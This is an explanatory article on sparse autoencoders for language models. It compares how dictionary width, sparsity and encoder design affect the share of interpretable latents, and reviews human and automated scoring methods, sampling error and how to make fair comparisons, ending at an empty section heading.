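# How dictionary width, sparsity and encoder design affect the share of interpretable latents in sparse autoencoders

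## Sparse autoencoders and the three settings compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to break that activity into pieces a person can understand. Each piece is a *latent*, a unit of the SAE that is off on most text and turns on when some pattern appears, such as Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has (dictionary width), how many are on at once (sparsity), and what rule switches them on (encoder design). These choices might affect the share of latents that are interpretable.

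### Why not just read the neurons?

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Later layers compute on that list, so it must contain whatever information they use about the token, such as that it sits inside a legal contract.

In the parts of the model called MLP layers, each number in the list is the output of one neuron. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because neurons often seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

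The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where two concepts are stored in a single number. The first concept adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently on 1% of tokens, both appear together on only 1 token in 10,000, so rare concepts can share space with few errors.

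Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that two concepts can have orthogonal directions that aren't aligned with the neurons. Every neuron then responds to both concepts, even though there are enough dimensions to represent them separately.

Researchers also disagree about how polysemantic neurons are. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong diagnosis, and estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons in a related model have a single or dominant role, though they grant that some are genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone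 and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026) measured in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* how many neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as before. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest.

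If the optimists are right, there is less need for SAEs, and training one is worthwhile only if its latents are clearer than neurons.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE reads the activation vector one *direction* at a time. It approximates the vector $x$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

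Here $d_i$ is the direction belonging to latent $i$, a list of numbers as long as $x$ itself. The weight $f_i$, which is zero or positive, is how strongly that latent is active on this token, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. This half of the network is the decoder. The encoder supplies the weights:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The encoder compares $x$ with the pattern in each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a bias to get that latent's *pre-activation*. The function $\sigma$ then turns most pre-activations into zeros. In the original design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

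Training adjusts all of this to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The original recipe penalises the sum of the $f_i$ (the L1 penalty) rather than the more natural number of active latents, because a count changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for adjusting the weights.

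Halving every $f_i$ and doubling the length of every $d_i$ halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, also prevent it, by multiplying each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its direction.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct unlabeled activation vectors from a few latents. The loss does not measure whether the latents are meaningful, so any interpretability is a side effect of sparse reconstruction. This makes "latent" a better word than the more common "feature", which suggests that a latent matches a concept the model uses before anyone has established that it does.

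### A worked example

Take an activation with four numbers, $x = (1.5,\ 3.5,\ 1.5,\ 1.5)$, and a dictionary of eight latents. Latents 1 to 4 point along the four axes, so $d_1 = (1,0,0,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1,0,0)$ and so on. The other four spread across all the axes:

- $d_5 = (½,\ ½,\ ½,\ ½)$
- $d_6 = (½,\ ½,\ -½,\ -½)$
- $d_7 = (½,\ -½,\ ½,\ -½)$
- $d_8 = (½,\ -½,\ -½,\ ½)$

Suppose the encoder's rows are these same directions, every encoder bias is −1.5, and the decoder offset is zero. Multiplying $x$ by each direction entry by entry and summing the products gives 1.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4, 1, −1 and −1. Adding the bias to each and setting negative results to zero leaves only latents 2 and 5 on, at strengths 2 and 2.5.

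The decoder then adds 2 × (0, 1, 0, 0) to 2.5 × (½, ½, ½, ½) and gets (1.25, 3.25, 1.25, 1.25). Each entry is off by 0.25, so the squared error is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which is small compared with 19, the squared length of $x$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × (2 + 2.5) = 0.70.

If latent 2 fired on legal contracts and latent 5 on dates, the description would be "a date in a contract", which is fairly informative. The raw entries of $x$ are much less helpful. Five of the eight directions have a nonzero first entry, so the 1.5 at the front of $x$ could have come from any of them.

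The same dictionary can rebuild $x$ perfectly by switching on latents 1 to 4 at 1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, but this only copies the raw numbers. The penalty is then 0.1 × 8, for a loss of 0.80, so the two-latent description has the lower loss despite its error. With more directions than dimensions, the same vector can be written in infinitely many ways, and the sparsity penalty favors those that use few latents.

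### Width, L0, fidelity and dead latents

*Dictionary width* is the number of latents in an SAE, which is eight in the toy case. *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Two latents were active on the one token above.

*Fidelity* is how much of the original survives the rewriting. The direct measure is squared error, or equivalently the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Another approach is to put $\hat{x}$ into the language model in place of $x$ and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, use a score called loss recovered:

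$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged.

This score makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing an activation damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a 16-million-latent SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4 that scores 98.2% by this measure. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

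A *dead* latent never or almost never fires on a large sample of text, and the rest are *alive*. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens. Dead latents are a serious problem in wide dictionaries. Gao et al. saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE. Templeton et al. trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from Anthropic, and found that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, respectively.

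The larger dictionaries have fewer alive latents than their width suggests. The 34-million-latent dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive latents, around 12 million. A dead latent has no firings to describe, so interpretability figures from a sample that includes dead latents aren't comparable with figures from a sample of only alive ones, even on the same SAE.

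### Four encoder designs

The encoders under comparison differ mainly in the function $\sigma$, the rule that switches latents on:

- **ReLU** keeps every positive pre-activation and zeroes the rest.
- **Gated** uses one path to set whether a latent fires and another to set how strongly.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it and leaves anything above it unchanged.
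- **TopK** keeps the *k* largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes all the others.

With TopK the builder simply chooses L0. The other designs reach it indirectly, through $\lambda$.

### Why sparsity costs fidelity

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and a fixed dictionary size, one typically can't make an SAE sparser without losing fidelity. A sum with fewer terms has fewer ways to match the input, as the toy example shows. With two latents allowed, latent 2 at strength 2 and latent 5 at strength 3 describe $x$ exactly. If only one is allowed, the best available is latent 5 at strength 4, which gives (2, 2, 2, 2) and a squared error of 3.

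A wider dictionary eases the squeeze, because a longer list is more likely to contain a direction close to the one a token needs. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, after training to convergence, in terms of the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\, +\, 0.26\ln k\, -\, 0.017\ln n\, -\, 0.042\,\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32\, -\, 0.085\ln k}$$

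With about a million latents and 32 active, the fit gives an error of 0.36, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. Raising the active count to 128 lowers the error to 0.28, while keeping 32 active and widening the dictionary to about 17 million latents lowers it to 0.30. In this range, quadrupling the number of active latents reduces the error slightly more than making the dictionary sixteen times as wide. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so the fit predicts that at a fixed $k$, widening the dictionary can't bring the error below a certain level. The fit holds only while $k$ is small.

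An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately at low L0 and still have meaningless latents, so a better trade-off between fidelity and sparsity, the aim of much work on encoder designs, does not by itself make a better SAE. Suppose we add a ninth latent to the toy dictionary, pointing straight along $x$. That latent alone can reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but its firing shows only that the activation was $x$. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both make this point in general form, noting that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything and reveal no structure. Someone therefore has to inspect the latents to judge whether they are interpretable.

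### What share of a random draw?

There are a lot of latents to look at.

| Study | Model | Dictionary widths |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 (4,096 studied closely) |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, two small open models | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | About 131,000 |
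| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Up to 16 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | About 1, 4 and 34 million |

These numbers are dictionary sizes, not counts of the concepts in a model, because the builder picks the width and many latents in a wide dictionary may overlap.

The best-known latents were not chosen at random. Bricken and colleagues describe the ones they examine in detail as "cherry-picked" to be easier to analyse, and Templeton and colleagues write that their showcase latents are "not intended to be a representative example". Such examples can show that interpretable latents exist, but they reveal very little about the typical latent. If only 1% of the 12 million alive latents in the largest Claude dictionary were interpretable, there would still be 120,000 to choose examples from.

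The more informative number is the *interpretable-latent rate*, the share of randomly drawn latents that pass a stated test of interpretability. Deciding what counts as passing is a separate problem. Given a test, one can measure whether the rate changes with width, L0 or the encoder. The direction of any change isn't obvious in advance. For example, widening a dictionary can split one broad latent into several narrow ones, which might be easier to describe because they fire on fewer things, or harder because they track distinctions nobody has a word for.

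The settings are also hard to vary one at a time. Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their dictionaries with the same L1 coefficient, which fixes the weight of the sparsity penalty but not L0, and the share of dead latents rose from 2% in the narrowest dictionary to 65% in the widest. A difference in interpretability between those two could come from width, a change in sparsity, or which latents survived training.

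## How the share of interpretable latents is measured

The interpretable-latent rate is the number of latents that pass a test divided by the number sampled. It depends on the test, the pass mark and the pool from which the latents are sampled. Changing the pass mark alone can change the rate substantially. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) built a test from five short texts, four on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't. Whoever takes the test has to pick the odd one out, and random guessing is right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They were right more than 80% of the time on a third of the latents, and less than 30% of the time on one in seven. The same answers therefore give an interpretable-latent rate of about 33% with a pass mark of 80%,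 and about 86% with a pass mark of 30%.

### Human ratings

The most direct test is to show people texts on which a latent fires and ask whether they can see what the texts have in common. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this for 81 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, 27 for each of three encoder designs (gated, TopK and JumpReLU). Five people each rated one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing which SAE it came from. They looked at examples from the latent's full range of activation strengths and answered yes, maybe or no to whether it was mostly about one thing. They also wrote a short explanation if they had one. This produced 405 ratings, 135 per design.

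That study closely followed the procedure in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which compared gated and ReLU SAEs using 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B. Raters in the gated SAE study decided whether some explanation fitted the latent's behavior, particularly on the examples that activated it most strongly. This test is probably easier to pass, so the "yes" ratings from the two studies aren't fully comparable.

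How "maybe" answers are counted can change which SAE appears to have more interpretable latents. The gated study scored no as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2, and compared averages. Suppose 100 latents from one SAE get 50 yeses, 30 maybes and 20 noes. Their average is 1.3, but the interpretable share is 50% if maybes count as noes and 80% if they count as yeses. A second SAE with 65 yeses and 35 noes also averages 1.3, but its share is 65% either way, so it has the higher share only if maybes count as noes.

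### Simulation

Rating latents by hand is slow, so most large studies use a language model instead. An *automated interpretability score* measures how well a language model, given a description of a latent, can predict where the latent fires.

The oldest version is simulation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran it on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, with Google's Gemini Flash in both roles:

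1. Gemini reads texts on which the latent fires to different degrees, with each token's activation converted to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation.
2. Gemini then gets the explanation and the texts without the activations, and predicts a number for every token.
3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

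Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists average 2, and the formula gives $60/\sqrt{48 \times 80}$, or about 0.97. The prediction missed one of the two firings, but this barely lowered the score because that firing was weak. Predicting 5 instead of 10 on the third token would give the same score, since correlation doesn't depend on scale.

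In this study, the second step used the same texts as the first, so an explanation that fits only those texts still gets full credit.

The score also depends on the choice of texts. Evaluations usually mix texts that activate the unit strongly with random ones, so a judge can score well by knowing only which texts are the active ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested this on 400 neurons from OpenAI's original release. Predicting each text's true average activation for every one of its tokens gives a mean correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, which were based on reading the explanations. No real judge knows the true averages, but the comparison shows that a respectable correlation doesn't require any skill at picking out tokens.

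### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced predicting how strongly a latent activates with a yes-or-no question about whether it activates at all. They reasoned that an SAE latent is off nearly all the time, so most of the prediction task is telling whether it is on.

In *detection*, the judge reads the description and a text, and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in the text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. To compare ways of writing descriptions, Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 100 texts that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. They estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $590 for detection and $680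 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

The two tests can disagree about the same description. For example, a latent might fire on the word "the" only in legal contracts but be described as "the word 'the'". This description does well in fuzzing because the marked words in the activating texts are all "the", while words marked at random in other texts mostly aren't. It is useless in detection because nearly every English text contains "the", so the judge will predict that the latent fires on nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

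Across 81 explanations, the rank correlation between the scores and human judgments of how well each explanation matched the text was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. All three scores track human judgment to some extent, but not closely enough to settle whether a particular latent is interpretable.

Chen found another problem with fuzzing in scores stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE latents and their descriptions. For 500 random latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small, 91% of the activating texts were cropped so that the strongest token was exactly in the middle. The middle token was therefore almost always marked in activating texts and almost never in non-activating ones. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the actual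 scoring. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts.

The site hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring code. If the marks in non-activating texts were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880. There is little sign that the models used the middle-token pattern, though only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. Still, a score of 0.838 is weaker evidence for a description than it seems, because a judge can score well without reading the description.

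### Anthropic's rubric, sort and contrastive tests

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well a latent's description matched the text on which it fired:

| Grade | Relation between description and text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Related only vaguely, or not near the tokens where the latent fires |
| 2 | Loosely related to those tokens, or related to text near them |
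| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent |

Claude's grades measure *specificity*, or how often the described concept is present when the latent fires. Claude sees only text on which the latent fires, so the grades can't measure *sensitivity*, or how often the latent fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way.

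Anthropic researchers later developed two tests that don't use a written description. In *Circuits Updates*, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) give the judge examples of text that activates a latent and have it choose between two options, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

The *contrastive* test starts from a list of concepts such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and the number 7. For each one, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves the concept. If a latent fires on one sentence and not the other, the judge sees examples of what activates the latent and has to say which of the two sentences activated it. The test was introduced because latents were often less consistent than they looked, such as a "flower" latent that fires on one description of a flower but not another.

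In the *sort* test, the judge sees the texts that most strongly activate each of two latents, then decides which latent a further text is more likely to activate. The test can be easy if the two latents are a random pair, since a vague idea of each may be enough to tell them apart. It is harder if they come from a cluster of latents with similar meanings.

Lindsey and colleagues average the contrastive results in two ways. One counts every answer equally, and the other weights each answer by how strongly the latent fired relative to its maximum. If the judge is right about a latent firing at 90% of its maximum and wrong about one firing at 10%, the plain average is 50% and the weighted average is 90%.

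Anthropic chose its measures from many candidates, keeping ones that improved as more latents or more training lowered the SAE's training loss. The team assumed that a lower loss means better latents. This is a sensible way to discard noisy measures, but if wider dictionaries score better on these measures, that is partly because the team selected measures on which they did.

### Why a mean score isn't a rate

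All the automated tests produce a score for each latent, and papers usually report the average. In the odd-one-out test, average human accuracy was 65%, but this isn't the share of latents that are interpretable. Every latent could have scored 65%, or 56% of them could have scored 100% and the rest 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing. With a pass mark of 80%, the share of interpretable latents would be zero in the first case and 56% in the second. Calculating the share requires the full distribution of scores and a pass mark, preferably chosen before seeing the scores.

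The average score can also stay steady across datasets while the scores of individual latents change. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents from Pythia-160M on four collections of text. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, was only 0.15. Latents that scored well on one collection often didn't score well on another.

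Some of this is legitimate, because a latent for programming syntax should look different on Wikipedia. But that doesn't explain the figure of 0.18 when the text stays the same and only the random draw of examples changes. So even if a rate is about the same each time, the verdict on any particular latent may not be reliable.

### Why testing only the strongest activations flatters a latent

Latents tend to look easiest to interpret on their strongest activations. In Paulo and Belrose's test, human accuracy was 78% on the strongest activations, against 65% overall. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include references to other bridges and tourist attractions. Someone who reads only the top twenty texts will conclude that the latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge, even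 if it often fires on something else.

Testing a description only on a latent's strongest activations can hide its failure to fit weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but predicted weaker activations poorly. Using examples from the whole activation range improved those predictions, though the descriptions were sometimes too broad to mean much.

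Templeton and colleagues defend caring more about strong activations on the reasonable grounds that these affect the language model's behavior most. By that argument, some unclear weak activations are tolerable if a latent's strong ones are clear. But a weak activation counts as much towards L0 as a strong one, and anyone using the SAE to interpret a token has to deal with both. Encoders also differ in how many weak activations they produce. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* notes that ReLU SAEs tend to have many weakly active latents because they lack a threshold to remove them. A test restricted to the strongest activations would miss this difference almost completely.

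### The SAEBench protocol

Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark applies one automated test to every SAE in a large collection. It is close to detection, and works as follows:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, in stretches of 128 tokens, and sample 1,000 latents that aren't dead.
2. For each latent, collect the texts that activate it most, plus others drawn with probability proportional to their activation. Highlight the tokens on which the latent fires.
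3. Have a language model write a description from these examples.
4. Assemble 14 test sequences: 10 random ones, 2 with the highest activations, and 2 drawn in proportion to activation.
5. Shuffle them, remove the highlighting, and have GPT-4o-mini predict from the description which ones activate the latent.

A latent's score is the share of the 14 predictions that are correct, which matches the formula in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

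A judge given a useless description might answer "none of these" every time. If no random sequence activates the latent, the judge is right about the 10 random sequences and wrong about the 4 activating ones, so it scores 10/14, or about 71%. A judge that finds two of the four activating sequences and wrongly picks no others scores 12/14, or about 86%. So for most latents the useful part of the scale runs from 71% to 100%, and a difference of a few points between two SAEs is more significant than it would be on a scale from 0% to 100%. Balanced accuracy would give the "none" answer 50%, the same as a coin flip.

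*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) runs two sanity checks, which test whether a score gets worse when a correct concept is made too narrow or too broad. Plain accuracy fails both because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these inputs dominate the score. Balanced accuracy fails the check for overly broad concepts, while the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve, both designed for rare events, pass. On ordinary text, if a latent fires in one sequence per thousand, answering "none" every time would be 99.9% accurate. SAEBench reduces this problem by making 4 of its 14 sequences activating ones.

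The 71% figure doesn't apply to latents that fire very often. Chen reports that SAEBench's test windows are 21 tokens long. If firings were independent, a latent active on 10% of tokens would fire in about 89% of these windows, making "all of these" an easy answer. The windows also put the strongest token in the middle, as on Neuronpedia, but the judge sees no marks, so it can't use the middle-token trick.

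SAEBench reports an average score and doesn't set a pass mark. Converting its scores to a pass rate would be risky because each latent is tested on only 14 sequences. If a latent's description lets the judge get each sequence right with probability 0.8, and the pass mark is 80%, the latent needs 12 correct out of 14 and has only about a 45% chance of passing. Averaging over 1,000 latents smooths out these chance errors, but they would still distort a pass rate, because the number of latents that pass by chance rarely equals the number that fail by chance.

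### Which latents are in the pool

Researchers usually sample only alive latents. If $d$ is the share of latents that are dead, the two possible rates are related by

$$\text{rate among all latents} = (1 - d) \times \text{rate among alive latents}$$

The three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet show how much this can matter. Suppose 70% of alive latents passed some test in each of them. This number is made up, but the dead shares are real:

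| Dictionary width | Dead | Passing, of alive latents (assumed) | Passing, of all latents | Number passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | 70% | 68.6% | 0.7 million |
| About 4 million | 35% | 70% | 45.5% | 1.9 million |
| About 34 million | 65% | 70% | 24.5% | 8.2 million |

Widening the dictionary left the interpretable share unchanged among alive latents, cut it by nearly two thirds among all latents, and produced eleven times as many interpretable latents. The share among alive latents is the right measure for someone who sees a latent fire and wants to know how likely it is to be interpretable. The share among all latents is more relevant to whether the extra width was worthwhile.

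Whether a latent counts as alive depends on the text used to test it. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with about 131,000 latents on 10 million tokens of web text, cut into stretches of 256 tokens, and 15% of the latents never fired. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% never fired. On text closer to the training data, 1% never fired, even with 256-token stretches. The amount of text also matters, because a latent that fires on average once per 5 million tokens has roughly an 86% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, but only a 33% chance in a sample of 2 million.

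A study that requires a minimum number of firings therefore excludes the rarest latents, and wide dictionaries may have more of them. In the same web text, about 30% of the latents in the 131,000-latent SAE fired fewer than 200 times, compared with about 10% in an SAE with 16,000 latents. A study that needs 200 examples per latent would exclude about three times as large a share of the wider dictionary, and the excluded latents could be more or less interpretable than the rest.

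Researchers who choose to draw every latent with equal probability learn almost nothing about the latents that fire most often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents in their SAEs fire on more than 10% of tokens, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain less than one of these on average. Yet 50 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens would supply an average of ten active latents per token. At an L0 of 75, that is over an eighth of what a person would see when reading the SAE's output.

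### Sampling error

Suppose two encoder designs both have a true rate near 70%, and a study rates 135 latents from each, as in the human ratings of gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{135} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{135}} \approx 0.056$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or about 11 percentage points either way. If one design scored 70% and the other 62%, the data would be compatible with no difference at all. They would also be compatible with a gap of 19 points, which would be a big deal. "No significant difference" in a study of this size rules out only large effects.

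With 100 latents from each design, the sample size Templeton and colleagues used to compare latents with neurons, the confidence interval for the difference in interpretable share would extend about 13 percentage points either way. With 1,000 from each, it would extend 4 points. A study would need about 650 latents per design to narrow the interval to 5 points either way, and about 1,300 per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference.

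This formula assumes the ratings are independent, but in practice the same few people do all the rating, and some are stricter than others. A study can account for this and narrow the interval by pairing latents. The gated study matched each gated latent with a ReLU latent from the same model, layer and location in the layer, rated by the same person, and analyzed the differences within pairs. If the two ratings in a pair have a correlation of 0.3, the interval shrinks from 11 points to about 9.

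Scoring more latents can make the sampling error of automated tests very small, but it doesn't reduce errors that affect every latent, such as those from a judge that scores 71% for answering "none".

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers usually separate the effects of width, L0 and encoder by varying one and keeping everything else the same. Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at each width on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty may miss these targets somewhat, so comparing curves across a range of L0 is better than comparing single SAEs.

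It's often impossible to match two SAEs on both L0 and fidelity. Suppose encoder A reconstructs activations better than encoder B when both have an L0 of 80, and A's fidelity falls to B's level only when A's L0 is reduced to 50. If sparser SAEs have clearer latents, A could have the same share of interpretable latents as B at equal L0 but a larger share at equal fidelity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked SAEs for human rating by L0, taking those closest to 20, 75 and 150. Lindsey and colleagues plotted test scores against reconstruction error, with width and training tokens fixed, which amounts to comparing at equal fidelity. Both methods are reasonable, but a design's better fidelity counts in its favor only in the second.

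Training creates a similar dilemma for width. On average, each latent fires on

$$\frac{\text{training tokens} \times L0}{\text{width}}$$

tokens during training, ignoring changes in L0 along the way. With 500 million tokens and an L0 of 80, this is about 9.8 million firings per latent in a dictionary of 4,096, and 610,000 in a dictionary of 65,536. The wider SAE's latents have a sixteenth as much data to learn from, so if they are worse, they may just be undertrained.

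Matching compute widens the gap in how many times each latent fires during training. Training compute grows with width times tokens, so the wider SAE could train on only a sixteenth of the tokens, and each of its latents would fire 1/256 as many times. Giving the wider SAE more tokens would even out the firings, but it would then use far more compute. Training every SAE until it stops improving, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did with 8 billion tokens per SAE, avoids most of the problem but takes a lot of compute.

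Differences in compute can also complicate comparisons between encoders. A gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute per training step than a ReLU SAE of the same width, so *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. This makes the comparison fair in terms of compute, but the SAEs then differ in width as well as encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

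The test has to stay fixed as well, including the text, the examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much each of these choices, and the SAE's design, contributes to the variation in scores. On both models and all four tests they tried, the testing choices together contributed more than the design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the design for less than 7%. Two SAEs scored in different papers, with different examples and judges, could easily rank in the opposite order if one team scored them both.

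## Random samples from small and large dictionaries

On small open models, wider dictionaries generally get higher automated interpretability scores, from about 4,000 latents up to about 1 million. There is less evidence for dictionaries with tens of millions of latents, which researchers have trained on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The studies mostly report average scores, which show whether latents become easier to describe as a dictionary widens, but not what share of them would pass an interpretability test.

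Karvonen and colleagues scored random latents from two collections of SAEs. Gao and colleagues measured how well simple text patterns predict when a latent fires, and Templeton and colleagues compared random latents with random neurons. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues scored latents at three widths while also changing L0.

| Study | Model | Widths | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
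| Karvonen and colleagues, their own SAEs | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | About 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 | A judge's accuracy on 1,000 random alive latents per SAE |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma Scope SAEs | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | About 16,000 to 1 million | The same |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Several | Precision and recall of text patterns |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | No comparison by width | A judge's predictions for 100 latents and 100 neurons |
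| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 6,144, 24,576 and 49,152 | An automated interpretability score |

### From 4,000 to 65,000 latents

Karvonen and colleagues made the cleanest comparison in 2025, using their own SAEs. They trained seven designs at each width, including ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and TopK, and found that automated interpretability scores generally rose with width in all seven.

Their main chart of this trend averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty don't hit their L0 targets exactly, so the wide SAEs in the average could be sparser than the narrow ones. They might then score higher for that reason alone, since sparser SAEs tend to do better on this test. But TopK sets L0 directly, so its averages cover the same L0 values at every width, and its scores also rose with width.

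Karvonen and colleagues found that width affected automated scores in the same direction before and after they improved their ReLU training. Their earlier results, released in December 2024, covered only ReLU and TopK among their own SAEs, and they reported "clear returns to increasing width" on the same kind of test. After improving the training, they reversed an earlier conclusion about feature absorption, which they now think was due to a large number of dead latents.

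A higher average score in a wide dictionary mostly reflects latents that the narrow one doesn't have. If every latent in a dictionary of 4,096 had an exact counterpart in a dictionary of 65,536, these counterparts would make up only 6% of the larger dictionary, and the other 94% would determine most of its average. So if the counterparts kept their old scores and the average went up, the additional latents must be easier to describe, on average, than the original ones. This is somewhat surprising, as one might expect an SAE to find the clearest concepts first and fill the remaining space with latents that are hard to interpret.

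### Did the wide dictionaries get enough training?

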